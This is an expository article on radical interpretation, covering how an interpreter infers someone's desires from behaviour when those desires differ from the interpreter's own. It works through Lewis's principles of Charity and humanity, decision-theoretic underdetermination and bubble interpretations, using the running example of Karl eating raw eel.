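# Inferring what a person wants from behaviour when their desires differ from the interpreter's own

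## The interpreter's problem

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a person believes, wants and means when the interpreter starts with no knowledge of that person's mind. The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced the term in 1973, and David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) widened the problem to include desires. People face milder versions of the task in ordinary life. Psychologists study how children and adults manage it, and computer scientists write programs that infer people's preferences from their choices. In all these settings, the same behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire. To choose among them, interpreters rely on assumptions about what people generally want, which are least reliable for people with unusual desires.

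Lewis called the person being interpreted Karl. Suppose Karl is eating raw eel with people the interpreter has never met, and the interpreter, who dislikes raw eel, wonders what Karl wants. He may like the taste. He may have bad joints and believe that raw eel will cure them. Or he may find it as unpleasant as the interpreter would, but eat it because his hosts caught it that morning and he wants their approval. His movements could be exactly the same in each case.

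### Beliefs, desires and the sum behind a choice

A belief is a person's view of how things are, and it comes in degrees. Karl can be nearly certain that eel helps joints, or merely think it worth a try. A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and a derived desire results from a basic desire together with a belief. If Karl likes the taste of eel, his desire for that taste is basic. If he eats eel for his joints, his basic desire is for relief from pain, and he wants to eat eel because he believes it will help. If he lost that belief, he would no longer want the eel, but he would still want relief.

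Desires also have strengths, which decision theorists write as numbers called utilities. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's degree of belief that the outcome will follow. Suppose relief has a utility of 10 for Karl and the taste of eel has a utility of −2. He thinks his joints have a 30 per cent chance of easing if he eats the eel and a 5 per cent chance if he doesn't.

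- Eating: 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1
- Leaving it: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

So Karl eats the eel. Then a doctor he trusts tells him that eel does nothing for joints. His confidence that it helps falls from 30 per cent to 5, the expected value of eating drops to −1.5, and he stops. If he had simply liked the taste, he would have kept eating.

That difference matters even if no doctor ever turns up. An interpretation (an assignment of beliefs and desires, with their strengths, to a person) fits if the behaviour it makes rational is the behaviour the person shows, or would show given other evidence. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis's theory, Elliott (2023) gives the example of a Karl who is afraid of clowns. Part of having that fear is that he would run from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never sees any.

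What has happened to Karl up to now is his life history, and it affects him in two ways. Some of it is evidence, which changes his beliefs, as the doctor's remark did. Some of it is training, which changes his basic desires: a child who gags on eel at four may love it at ten, after six years of eel on Sundays. Raw eel is Lewis's own example here. Karl, he wrote, may or may not have learned to like it. (Lewis thought that training also shapes how people reason from their evidence, for instance whether they learn to beware of hasty generalization.)

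### The problem as Lewis set it

Lewis gives his interpreter far more data than any real interpreter would have. The interpreter knows how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his whole physical past, and which physical events in him depend on which others. From these facts alone, the interpreter has to derive Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Because the data include no mental facts, even "behaviour" has to mean bare movement, such as fingers travelling along certain paths with a certain force. "He is eating to please his hosts" can't be part of the data because it already attributes a desire to Karl.

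Asking Karl what he wants doesn't solve the problem, because the interpreter doesn't yet know what his words mean. And if Karl will eat eel to please his hosts, he may well praise it to please them too. On the method Lewis favoured, the interpreter treats speech as more behaviour to explain. The interpreter first uses everything Karl does to work out his beliefs and desires, and then works out his language.

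Lewis thought the problem could be solved because people share a common-sense theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires, perception and action are normally related. An interpretation of Karl has to roughly conform to this theory. Lewis drew six principles from it, most of them about language. The two that most constrain which desires the interpreter can attribute to Karl are Rationalization and Charity. Under Rationalization, the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does, so that his act has the highest expected utility of those open to him. Under Charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing and desiring what the interpreter thinks he ought to, with some allowance for the life he has led.

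Rationalization allows at least three explanations of why Karl eats the eel, since liking the taste, having bad joints and being watched by his hosts would each give him a good reason to eat it. It may also allow far stranger ones. In an interview in Imperfect Cognitions, *The Nature of Representation* (2015), the philosopher Robbie Williams describes arguments that "wild and crazy" interpretations can rationalize a person's actions in the light of the evidence. Charity therefore has to rule some explanations out. An interpreter who dislikes raw eel but wants healthy joints and the good opinion of hosts will find those motives more charitable explanations than the taste. If Karl does like eel, the interpreter has followed both principles and still favoured the wrong explanations at first.

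### Finding out what Karl wants, and what makes it true

Lewis wanted to know what makes it true that Karl has the beliefs and desires he has, or, as he put it, "how do the facts determine these facts?" If Karl wants the taste of eel, then something about the physical world makes that so, and Lewis wanted to know what. He said outright that he was not asking how anyone could find out Karl's beliefs and desires, though an observer across the table needs to know how to find out what Karl wants. He added that the interpreter who knows all the physics was only a way of dramatizing his question, which readers could accept or ignore.

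The chapter *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* presents radical interpretation as the problem of how to read another person's states and behaviour in one's own terms, without bias or distortion. That is a real problem, and anyone who has to deal with a real person will care about it more than about Lewis's question. But a full solution to it could leave Lewis's question unanswered. Lewis is partly to blame for readers confusing the two, since he begins by asking them to imagine that they have set out to know someone, Karl, as a person.

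One philosophical view closes the gap between the questions. In *Interpretivism*, Alex Byrne uses the title term for the claim that a person has a given belief or desire exactly when an ideal, suitably informed interpreter would attribute it, and that this is true a priori. If so, such an interpreter could not miss any of Karl's desires. Byrne finds this view in Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and says that Lewis certainly did not hold it. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, counts Lewis as an interpretivist, but he uses the term differently. He means that people have whatever mental states best rationalize their actions, given certain constraints, which doesn't require even an imaginary interpreter.

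Lewis's own answer appeals to causes. Common sense associates each mental state with a typical causal role, meaning the state's usual causes and effects. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis wrote that the name of a mental state means the state that typically occupies that role. Roughly speaking, then, Karl wants the taste of eel if he is in the inner state that typically leads people to eat eel when it is on offer and they have no reason not to.

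In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis complained that his original problem had been too individualistic. He compared people to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular number stored in register 17 because of what that state typically does in calculators of that model. Lewis held that a defective unit in that state still has that number in register 17, even though the state does something different in it. On his account, the right scheme of interpretation for Karl, the person being interpreted, is the one that does best for Karl's kind as a whole. Karl has the desires that scheme assigns to him, even if it does badly in his case. So if Karl is unusual, he might really desire fame even though the best interpretation of him alone would leave that desire out.

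An observer who explained Karl's behaviour perfectly, but no one else's, could therefore be wrong about what Karl wants. Lewis left himself a way out of this strange result. If people's brains turned out to differ enormously, the relevant kind might include only Karl and the ways he might have been, and the correction would make little difference.

If all the physical facts together left it open whether Karl wants the taste or the cure, no observer could find out which he wants, because there would be no fact to find. But an observer who can't tell may just lack some of the facts. The same assumption can also need two quite different defences. If someone guesses that Karl dislikes raw eel because most people she knows dislike it, a survey could show whether her guess is reasonable. Someone who holds that fitting Charity is part of what it is to have a desire is making a much larger claim,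 and needs an argument that no survey of tastes could supply.

Most work on unusual desires is mainly about either what makes a person's desires what they are or how others can find out what that person wants. Lewis addresses the first question when he argues that perverse interpretations can fit everything a person does, and when he proposes Charity and the later principle of humanity as remedies. Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter should assign Karl the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived his life. Williams's theory also addresses the first question. In *Book Symposium*, Pautz describes it as a set of reductive definitions of mental states, illustrated by the interpretation of an imaginary ancestor. Experiments on how children and adults infer other people's desires address the second question, as do algorithms that learn preferences from one person's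 choices or from many people's. The puzzle of how anyone could know what an unusual person would have wanted after a different life is also about finding out. Both questions raise the issue of whether an interpreter can avoid judging which desires are reasonable, and the answer may differ between them.

### Where a difference in desire comes from

A desire can be common even if the interpreter lacks it. If Karl comes from a town where everyone eats raw eel, his desire to eat it is ordinary there, and the interpreter is the exception. Here, an unusual desire means a basic desire that few others share, whatever its merit. How much trouble a difference in desires causes the interpreter depends largely on its origin.

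A difference in desires often comes from a difference in beliefs. Karl and the interpreter both want to be free of pain, but Karl thinks eel will help. Their basic desires match, and only the derived ones differ. The interpreter can find out what Karl has seen and heard, work out what he would believe as a result, and check that guess by giving him new evidence, as the doctor did. Elliott's reconstruction of Lewis's simplest model covers this case. In the model, Karl assigns a probability and a utility to each way the world might be, and new evidence changes only the probabilities.

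Differences in training are harder for the interpreter to handle. Suppose that Karl grew up beside an estuary and learned to like eel there. His basic desires then do differ from hers, and a physical difference, such as one in their joints, can't explain this away. She can still ask what a childhood like Karl's would have done to her own tastes, but she may not know. Lewis wrote that if people knew from common sense exactly how training affects basic values, they could build that knowledge into a better version of Charity. If they don't, they must idealize those effects away and apply the principle loosely. His simple model leaves out changes in basic desires, an omission he counted among its "dire" simplifications. The interpreter can also look at Karl's brothers, who ate at the same table. If they all like eel, that is good evidence that their upbringing contributed.

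Karl may instead have been different from the start. Suppose he grew up next door to the interpreter, with the same meals, the same school and much the same books, and loved raw eel from the first mouthful. Nothing in his life history would explain this. The interpreter reasons as she did before: "I have had nearly the life he has had, and I don't want raw eel, so he must be eating it for some other reason." This reasoning worked when the difference lay in belief or training. Here it leads her to a false conclusion, and she can't detect the error from his life history because their lives really are alike.

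She can also attribute plenty of other reasons to him. An odd belief combined with an ordinary desire can usually explain the same behaviour as an odd desire, and a charitable interpreter will tend to prefer the odd belief. Further evidence helps. If Karl goes on eating after the doctor has spoken and the hosts have left the room, it looks doubtful that he is eating for his joints or for the hosts' approval. She can still suppose that he distrusts doctors, or that he thinks eel brings luck, but each new explanation requires another assumption, and eventually it is simpler to accept that he likes eel. She will probably reach that conclusion, since she knows what it is to like a food. It is much harder for her to attribute a desire that resembles nothing of her own. Elliott quotes a later passage in which Lewis allows that there is no disputing about tastes, and then says that "a bedrock craving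 for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

Other people are also less help here. To understand a trained taste, the interpreter could consult people with the same training, but few people share an unusual desire, and those few may have nothing visible in common. Lewis's appeal to Karl's kind makes this worse in one respect, because the best scheme for the kind depends mostly on typical cases and may fit poorly if Karl's inner states work differently from everyone else's.

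A desire present from the start may still well have a physical basis, perhaps in Karl's palate or his brain, and an interpreter who knows all the physics has that information. An observer at the table doesn't, and she usually can't even tell whether an adult's desire was present from the start or came from training too early for anyone to remember. Lewis's 1974 paper gives her little help. He insisted that Karl's desires need only approximately match the interpreter's, but he explained the allowed mismatch by differences in evidence and training. He did not discuss a Karl whose basic values were different from the start.

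## How far behaviour alone narrows down desires

An interpreter who set Charity aside would have only Karl's evidence and behaviour to go on. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), an article mainly about what makes some properties more natural than others, Lewis worked out how much she could infer from them. He described an interpretation by a pair of functions, P and U. P gives the probability Karl would assign to each possible world (a complete way for things to be) before he had any evidence. U gives the utility of each world for Karl, representing his basic desires. When Karl receives evidence e, he discards the worlds that conflict with it and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1. The result is P given e.

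P and U fit Karl if, whatever body of evidence e he had, he would act so as to maximize expected utility according to U and P given e. This is a stronger demand than Lewis made in 1974, when, as Elliott points out, he asked only that an interpretation give Karl good reasons for what he actually does. The later definition also covers what Karl would have done with different evidence, even if it had been different all his life. But U stays the same whatever the evidence, so the definition leaves aside how different training might have changed his basic desires.

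### Evidence that Karl never received

Elliott uses a branching diagram to explain why hypothetical behaviour should count. In a version with eel, Karl is in state S0 before lunch. His hosts carry in the eel without comment (e1), which puts him in state S1, and he starts to eat. If a doctor had rung first to say that eel does nothing for joints (e2), Karl would have gone into a different state, S2. From S1, he would go into S3 if the hosts left the room (e3), or S4 if one of them mentioned that the eel is three days old (e4). In each state there is something that Karl does, or would do if he got there.

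The interpreter wants to know what Karl desires in S1, with the fork in his hand. His behaviour in S3 and S4 matters because it has to make sense given her P and U for S1, once she has updated P on the new evidence. S2 also matters, even though Karl can no longer get there, because he reached S1 from S0. Her P for S1 must therefore come from an earlier probability function, updated on the arrival of the eel, and her U must be the one he had before lunch. If she instead updates that earlier function on the phone call and keeps the same U, what he would have done in S2 has to make sense given the result. The call never came, but if Karl would have believed the doctor and still eaten the eel, he wasn't eating it for his joints.

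Elliott's reason, which also underlies his example of the fear of clowns, is that a state of mind is partly defined by what it would lead to. A real observer sees only one path through the diagram and has to guess the others from other meals and other people. Lewis's ideal interpreter could in principle calculate them from the physics.

### Eel or bread

Suppose that Karl can have eel or bread, and that bread is worth 3 to him.

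- Reading A: Karl likes eel, and the taste is worth 6.
- Reading B: Karl dislikes eel, and the taste is worth −2. But he gives a probability of 0.8 to its curing his joints, and a cure is worth 10. Eel is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6.

He takes the eel on both readings. Offering him cheese or soup instead of bread wouldn't help the interpreter tell the readings apart, because eel is worth 6 to him on both, so he would make the same choice. She has to change his evidence, so she tells him that eel cures nothing. If he believes her completely, the value of eel drops to −2 on reading B and he takes the bread, while on reading A he keeps eating the eel.

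But Karl has learned only that she said eel cures nothing. On reading B, he prefers eel as long as he gives the cure a probability above 0.5, because at 0.5 eel is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, the same as bread. Suppose he is sure she would say that eel cures nothing if that were true, and gives a probability q to her saying it even if eel worked, perhaps because she hates eel. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, his new probability for the cure is 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2). If q is 0.1, his new probability is about 0.29, eel is worth about 0.9, and he takes the bread. If q is 0.5, his new probability is about 0.67, eel is worth about 4.7, and he keeps eating it. He switches to bread only if q is below 0.25.

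A Karl who likes eel and a Karl who wants a cure but distrusts the interpreter would therefore react to her remark in the same way. Her test separates the readings only if she already knows how far he trusts her, which is another belief she has to attribute to him. She could send for a doctor, or wait a year and see whether he gives up eel when his knees are no better. Each test rules out some versions of reading B. Lewis's definition lets the interpreter use the results of all such tests together, including those nobody will ever run. Reading A and a version of B on which something would persuade Karl that eel is useless can't both fit, because they predict different behaviour somewhere in the diagram.

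### Two readings that no evidence separates

Other pairs of readings predict the same behaviour in every situation. Suppose Karl's knees hurt, and he thinks he has either a passing strain or a lasting disease. What he eats will not affect which one he has. If it is a strain, the pain will go away by itself, and eel will only taste nasty. If it is the disease, eel will relieve the pain.

| Reading | Option | Utility if strain | Utility if disease | Expected utility |
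|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful Karl (probabilities 1/2 and 1/2) | Eel | −2 | 12 | 5 |
| | Bread | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gloomy Karl (probabilities 1/4 and 3/4) | Eel | −2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| | Bread | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Hopeful Karl thinks the two conditions are equally likely. Gloomy Karl thinks the disease is three times as likely as a strain, but that eel and bread will both matter to him only a third as much if he has it. Both take the eel, and Gloomy Karl's expected utility for each food is half of Hopeful Karl's.

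This works for any number of states, provided that Karl's acts don't influence them. Write s for a state and U(a, s) for the utility of doing a in that state. The expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) U(a, s)

where Σ means a sum over all the states. Now pick any positive number c(s) for each state. Multiply each state's probability by its c(s), then divide by the total, K = Σ c(s) P(s), so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Finally, divide every utility in that state by c(s):

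P′(s) = c(s) P(s) / K

U′(a, s) = U(a, s) / c(s)

When the interpreter multiplies the new probabilities by the new utilities, each c(s) cancels:

EU′(a) = Σ P′(s) U′(a, s) = EU(a) / K

K is positive and the same for every act, so the ranking of acts stays the same. In the example, P = (1/2, 1/2) and c = (1, 3), which gives K = 1/2 + 3/2 = 2. Gloomy Karl's expected utilities are therefore half of hopeful Karl's.

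New evidence doesn't help tell the two readings apart. It replaces P(s) with P(s | e), the same cancellation takes place, and the divisor becomes Σ c(s) P(s | e). The new divisor may not be 2, but it is still the same for every act Karl is choosing among. Suppose Karl gets a scan result that is twice as likely with the disease as with a strain. Hopeful Karl's probability of disease rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and gloomy Karl's from 3/4 to 6/7. Eel now scores 7.33 and bread 3 on the hopeful reading, while eel scores 3.14 and bread 1.29 on the gloomy one. The ratio is the same, so Karl chooses eel on both readings.

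Karl's behaviour still reveals something about his desires, since on both readings he would take bread if he knew he had a strain and eel if he knew he had the disease. But it leaves open how much things matter to him in one state compared with the other, and it can leave open which state he wants to be in. If the interpreter adds 100 to every utility in the disease column, she raises eel and bread equally, so his choices stay the same, but her interpretation now implies that Karl hopes he has the disease. That would be a very unusual desire, but it will never affect what he does as long as he can't make the disease more or less likely. If he could change that likelihood, say by resting his knees, K would differ from act to act and the derivation would no longer guarantee the same choices.

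Economists came across this problem in work on insurance, because money may be worth more or less to people when they are ill. They call utilities that vary with circumstances in this way state-dependent. Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that with such utilities, no observations could uniquely separate a person's tastes from their beliefs. Programs that learn preferences from choices have a similar difficulty separating a reward function, which represents what a person wants as numbers, from a planner, which models how the person acts on those wants. In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed that it could help to know what the person would choose if the probabilities were stipulated. For example, if Karl supposes that strain and disease are equally likely, hopeful Karl still takes the eel, by 5 to 3, but gloomy Karl takes the bread, by 2 to 1.

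But Karl has to suppose that the odds are even, not just hear it from a doctor. Gloomy Karl would hear the doctor, still think the disease three times as likely, and eat the eel. And an interpreter who doesn't yet understand Karl's language can't ask him to suppose anything.

Even if the two readings never lead to different behaviour, the difference between them matters when someone else has to choose for Karl. A doctor who knows that the odds are even, and wants to order him the lunch he would most value, should order eel for hopeful Karl and bread for gloomy Karl. All his past meals fit both readings equally well.

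### What the uniqueness theorems assume

Some results in decision theory seem to show that a person's choices fix their beliefs and desires. Representation theorems show that if a person's preferences meet certain axioms, there is a probability function P and a utility function U under which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Leonard Savage proved the best-known of these theorems in 1954. *Realism and representations in decision theory* notes that Savage's axioms yield a unique probability function but require infinitely many states.

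Savage achieved this by assuming that each consequence has the same utility in every state. If a loaf of bread is a consequence, it is worth the same to Karl whether he is ill or well. This assumption rules out gloomy Karl before the interpreter looks at any behaviour. Savage's P is unique only among interpretations that share it.

Under Savage's axiom P4, if Karl would rather bet on rain than on sunshine to win a loaf, he must also prefer to bet on rain to win an eel, a hat or anything else he wants. Someone who would rather win an umbrella if it rains but an ice cream if the sun shines breaks this rule, however likely he thinks rain is. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, showed that dropping P4 from Savage's system leaves expected utility with state-dependent utilities. But obeying P4 doesn't prove that a person's utilities are the same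 in every state, because hopeful Karl could obey it in all his bets and gloomy Karl would make the same bets.

Savage also needed Karl to have preferences about constant acts, which produce the same consequence in every state, and he needed one such act for every consequence. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (2021), Hattiangadi and Stefánsson objected that many of these acts are impossible, and that a sensible person knows it. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu had shown in 2018 that two constant acts are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that two are still too many. If Karl thinks there is any chance that a meteorite will soon kill everyone, a constant act must have the same consequence in that state as in one where humanity lasts another 200,000 years.

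Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, does without constant acts. Jeffrey treated everything that Karl might do or hope for as a proposition, with a probability and a desirability, meaning how good it would be to learn that the proposition was true. A proposition that is bound to be true has a desirability of zero. But Karl's preferences then fix only the product of each proposition's probability and desirability. In symbols, if p and u represent his preferences, so do

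q(X) = p(X) (1 + k u(X))

v(X) = u(X) / (1 + k u(X))

for any number k that keeps 1 + k u(X) positive throughout. Multiplying q by v gives back p times u. Suppose that under p Karl gives probability 0.4 to his knees getting better by spring, which has a desirability of 1, and 0.5 to rain tomorrow, about which he doesn't care. If k is 0.5, recovery rises to 0.6 and rain stays at 0.5. So his preferences don't even show which of the two he thinks more likely. Unlike the trick with gloomy Karl, this one works even when his acts influence what happens. Uniqueness returns if Karl's utilities have no bounds, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like that, and they see no reason why someone should need unbounded desires to have any desires at all.

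### A trilemma, and whether Lewis needed the theorems

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use these results against the claim that an interpreter who knew all the physical facts could work out what a person believes and wants. They argue that every existing theorem faces at least one of three problems.

- Underdetermination: the person's preferences are compatible with conflicting interpretations, as in Jeffrey's theory.
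- Inapplicability: the axioms ask so much that no actual person comes close to meeting them, as with Savage's constant acts.
- Inaccessibility: the theorem needs information that the interpreter can't get from physical facts.

Repairs to Jeffrey's theory tend to rely on facts that an interpreter can't get from behaviour. James Joyce restored uniqueness by adding facts about which propositions a person believes more strongly than others, but the interpreter was supposed to discover the person's beliefs. Richard Bradley added preferences between conditional statements. For example, Karl might prefer learning "if there is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if there is beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karl chicken with white wine or beef with beer and see which he takes, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that she can't devise a choice that would reveal which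 conditional he prefers. They add that Bradley didn't intend his theorem for this purpose.

Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on a representation theorem. He distinguishes the requirements of a decision theory from those of a theorem about it. Jeffrey's theorem, for instance, needs preferences over an uncountable infinity of propositions, but a person could act just as Jeffrey's theory says without having them. Whether preferences alone fix a unique set of beliefs and desires would matter only to someone who thought that preferences had to settle everything. Lewis also took a person's evidence into account and limited which beliefs and desires an interpreter may reasonably attribute.

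Elliott also criticises the usual method of discovering preferences, which is to see what a person would choose from a smaller set of options. Suppose that Karl is cycling along a two-lane path and another cyclist is coming towards him in his lane. Karl would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other rider go round him than stop. If he can't change lanes but doesn't know this, he will try to anyway. If he finds out, he may well conclude that the other rider can't change lanes either, and stop. An interpreter using the usual method would then wrongly infer that Karl had preferred stopping to carrying on all along. Taking away an option changes Karl's evidence, so the interpreter has to consider what Karl has learned.

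Elliott's reading of Lewis is more convincing. In 1983 Lewis argued that fit leaves interpretation radically indeterminate, which would be strange if he thought a theorem had solved the problem. The other reading has some basis, since Lewis said in a letter Elliott quotes that his ideas should sound like the project of recovering probabilities and utilities from choices between gambles. This doesn't undermine Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's point about choices. If anything, Lewis agreed with them that choices were not enough.

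### Bubbles

Lewis's own argument starts from pairs of worlds in which Karl receives the same evidence and behaves in the same way. Lewis called such worlds equivalent. One might be an ordinary world, and the other a world where "everything unobserved by the subject is horrendously nasty". Suppose Karl gives the ordinary world a probability of 0.09 and a utility of 10, and the nasty one a probability of 0.01 and a utility of −10. Together they have a probability of 0.1 and an average utility, weighted by probability, of 8. Swapping the two pairs of figures changes neither the total probability nor the average utility, and fit depends only on those. So the new interpretation fits just as well, although under it Karl expects and wants everything he doesn't observe to be horrendously nasty.

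Lewis conjectured that a more realistic model would still allow such swaps, but he didn't prove it.

*Representational Scepticism* (Williams, 2016) illustrates the argument with a seesaw. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end, out of reach. He hits the near end, the notes fly up and he catches them. On the natural reading, he believes he lives in a normal world and wants to be rich in it. On a bubble interpretation, he believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. On this second reading, he is nearly certain that the world isn't normal and doesn't care what happens if it is. Both readings explain why he hits the seesaw.

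Williams then sorts worlds into cells, putting two worlds in the same cell when no evidence Karl could receive and no act he could choose distinguishes them. He proves that, in general, Karl's choices can fix at most the total probability and average value of each cell. This remains true however much Karl learns, because new evidence never splits a cell. Within a cell, the interpreter can swap the figures as Lewis did, spread the probability evenly, or give all of it to a world with nothing outside the bubble. The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. It may end at the walls for someone in a windowless room and be enormous for someone looking at the stars.

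The proof depends on how Karl makes decisions. It works in Jeffrey's theory, where an act's value is how good the news of it would be. Williams points out that Lewis's original argument fails under causal decision theory, which Lewis accepted and where an act's value depends on what it would bring about. Williams then looks for versions that avoid this problem.

Karl's hosts needn't worry that he thinks the world stops a few hundred miles away, but a milder version of the problem affects anyone with strange desires about distant things. As Williams says, people can't choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies. If Karl badly wants that fly to live, he can't show it by helping the fly. He can tell his hosts, but talking is behaviour too, and they may reasonably think he is joking.

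Williams describes several possible reactions. One is to accept that there is no fact about whether people think of the wider world or only of their own bubble. Another is to stop trying to explain belief and desire by how well they make sense of behaviour. Lewis kept that approach but added that interpretation also requires presumptions about which basic values a person is likely to have, which enough evidence about that person can override.

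## Assuming that the person shares our basic values

Lewis dealt with bubbles by presuming something about what people basically value. The simplest presumption is that Karl shares the interpreter's values, since those are the ones she knows best. Lewis had already described a crude version of this presumption and a better one in 1974. He and others later turned to a principle that takes more account of the life Karl has led.

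### Giving Karl the interpreter's own desires

On the crude version of Charity, the interpreter attributes her own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever the other constraints allow. Lewis illustrated it with a line from Davidson, who hoped to find the other person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all judged by the interpreter's own standards. In a later passage that Lander University (2005) quotes, Davidson defended something like this, arguing that an interpreter can make sense of what people say and do only if she sees them as much like herself in their overall coherence and correctness.

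A sensible interpreter assumes only that the other person shares her basic desires, because most of what people want on a given afternoon depends on their beliefs about that afternoon. Suppose she wants to be home by six because her cat needs feeding. It would be absurd for her to assume that Karl shares all her desires until she learns otherwise, since she would then have to assume that he also wants to be home by six, though he has no cat.

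The fundamental rule in Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) is to attribute the desires that a person ought to have. On a first pass, these are desires for survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Mentioning one of them usually ends a series of "why?" questions. If Karl says he is eating because he is hungry, nobody asks why he wants to stop being hungry. The interpreter can then add derived desires for whatever Karl believes is good for him or is the best means to something else he wants.

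Everyone has desires more specific than the ones on that list. Dennett points out that language lets people express very specific desires, such as one for a two-egg mushroom omelet with French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. No observer could attribute that desire to someone who never spoke. But having to put a desire into words can also make it more specific than it was. Dennett imagines a waiter asking someone who orders baked beans how many he wants. Similarly, if Karl's hosts ask which kind of eel he prefers, he may name one out of politeness even if he has no preference, and they may then serve it to him for years.

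Dennett says that bizarre or harmful desires need special stories, as false beliefs do. The story behind a false belief consists mainly of true beliefs. For example, Karl falsely believes that eel heals joints because Jones told him so, and he is right that Jones said it, is clever and was not trying to deceive him. A similar story about a strange desire would trace it back to ordinary desires. That works if Karl is eating eel for his joints, but it can't work if his strange desire is basic. Dennett does not say what kind of story would explain a basic strange desire.

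### One set of values for two people

Lewis thought it would be more charitable to allow for Karl's circumstances. Karl's evidence and training may have understandably led him into error, so the interpreter shouldn't attribute beliefs or desires to him that he has had no reason to share. She should even attribute to him the mistakes she would have made in his place.

In his improved version of Charity, Lewis therefore compared the ways in which two people come to have their beliefs and desires. There must be one method of learning from evidence that would lead from the interpreter's evidence to roughly her beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. There must also be one system of basic values, V, that produces roughly the right desires for each of them:

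V(her beliefs) ≈ her desires

V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

Suppose Karl is staying with the interpreter in July and wants his bedroom window shut at night, whereas she would want it open. She can test whether they share basic values.

1. She starts with herself. A cool room is worth 2 to her, and a fever is worth −20. She is sure that night air doesn't cause fevers, so an open window is worth 2 and a shut one is worth 0.
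2. She considers Karl's evidence. He grew up beside a marsh, where people who slept with their windows open often came down with a fever. With that evidence, she too would have blamed the night air. She estimates that he gives a probability of 0.2 to an open window's making him ill.
3. She applies her own values to his beliefs. An open window is worth 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2 to Karl, and a shut one is still worth 0.
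4. She compares the result with what he does, which is to shut the window.

The same V produces both her desire for an open window and Karl's for a shut one. Their apparent difference in values was a difference in belief, and his belief had some basis, since mosquitoes from a marsh can carry malaria through an open window. If she tells him about mosquitoes and fits a screen, she can expect him to open the window once he thinks the risk is below 10 per cent.

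The same marsh was full of eels, and Karl learned to like them raw. The taste is worth 6 to him and −2 to the interpreter. Suppose they agree about everything else, including what eel does for joints and how the hosts will feel if nobody eats it. V must still assign a single value to the taste of raw eel. A value of −2 is wrong for Karl, 6 is wrong for the interpreter, and 2, halfway between, is wrong for both. Asking Karl more about his beliefs won't help her, because they have no difference in belief left to find.

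She could try describing their values more abstractly, so that V is the same for both of them again. Perhaps she and Karl both want food they enjoy, and merely have different, correct beliefs about which foods those are. But she could explain away any difference like this, by saying that both of them want whatever they care about. If sharing basic values meant no more than that, Charity would rule out nothing, not even the bubble interpretations. Lewis instead treated a learned liking for raw eel as a change in a person's basic values.

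### What "approximately" allows

Lewis dealt with the eel case by using the word "approximately", but he didn't say how close the match had to be. Raw eel is one of thousands of things that Karl and the interpreter might care about, so V can describe both of them roughly even if it is wrong about eel. If Karl cared nothing for his own pain or anyone else's, it would be much less clear that he and the interpreter shared V.

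Lewis explained the mismatch by training, but his condition only compares the desires that people end up with. It therefore leaves more room for inborn differences than his explanation suggests. Karl could have loved eel from the first mouthful or acquired the taste at ten. The principle gives the interpreter little practical help, though, because she knows that Karl's basic values may differ from hers but has no idea where.

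Lewis was willing to build the effects of training into Charity only if they were part of common sense, not if they were known only through science. He wanted to explain what people already mean by words such as "desire", and he thought that using specialist knowledge would change the subject. An interpreter who only wants to find out whether Karl likes eel has no reason to accept this restriction. If psychologists discovered that most children come to like a food after ten helpings, she could ask his mother how often he ate eel as a child.

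### The principle of humanity

Richard Grandy (1973), in *Reference, meaning, and belief*, named a different rule the "principle of humanity". Under this rule, the interpreter should assume that Karl's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world in much the same way as her own. She can attribute to him false beliefs, and desires she doesn't share, as long as she can see how someone in his circumstances would have come to have them.

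Lewis adopted the name in 1983. In a passage Elliott quotes, he called for interpretations that give people attitudes "that we would deem reasonable for one who has lived the life" they have. This resembles the improved version of Charity, but Elliott warns against equating the two. Lewis's 1974 version of Charity applies to one person, given that person's evidence. The later principle is part of an account of how common sense assigns beliefs and desires to the inner states typical of a whole kind.

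The later principle, humanity, also has a smaller role. Lewis put fit first, so assumptions about reasonable desires are used only to choose among interpretations that fit equally well. Elliott compares this with choosing a zero and a unit for a temperature scale. The comparison is limited because, unlike the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, the choice of interpretation can affect what someone should cook for Karl.

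Lewis wrote very little about which desires are reasonable. His examples of unreasonable ones include the craving for a saucer of mud and some artificial patchworks. Elliott mentions a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. An interpreter can safely assume that Karl doesn't want that. But most unusual desires are not patchworks. A love of raw eel is as simple as a love of bread, so a rule against gerrymandered desires doesn't help the interpreter decide whether Karl has it.

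### What I would want and what would be reasonable

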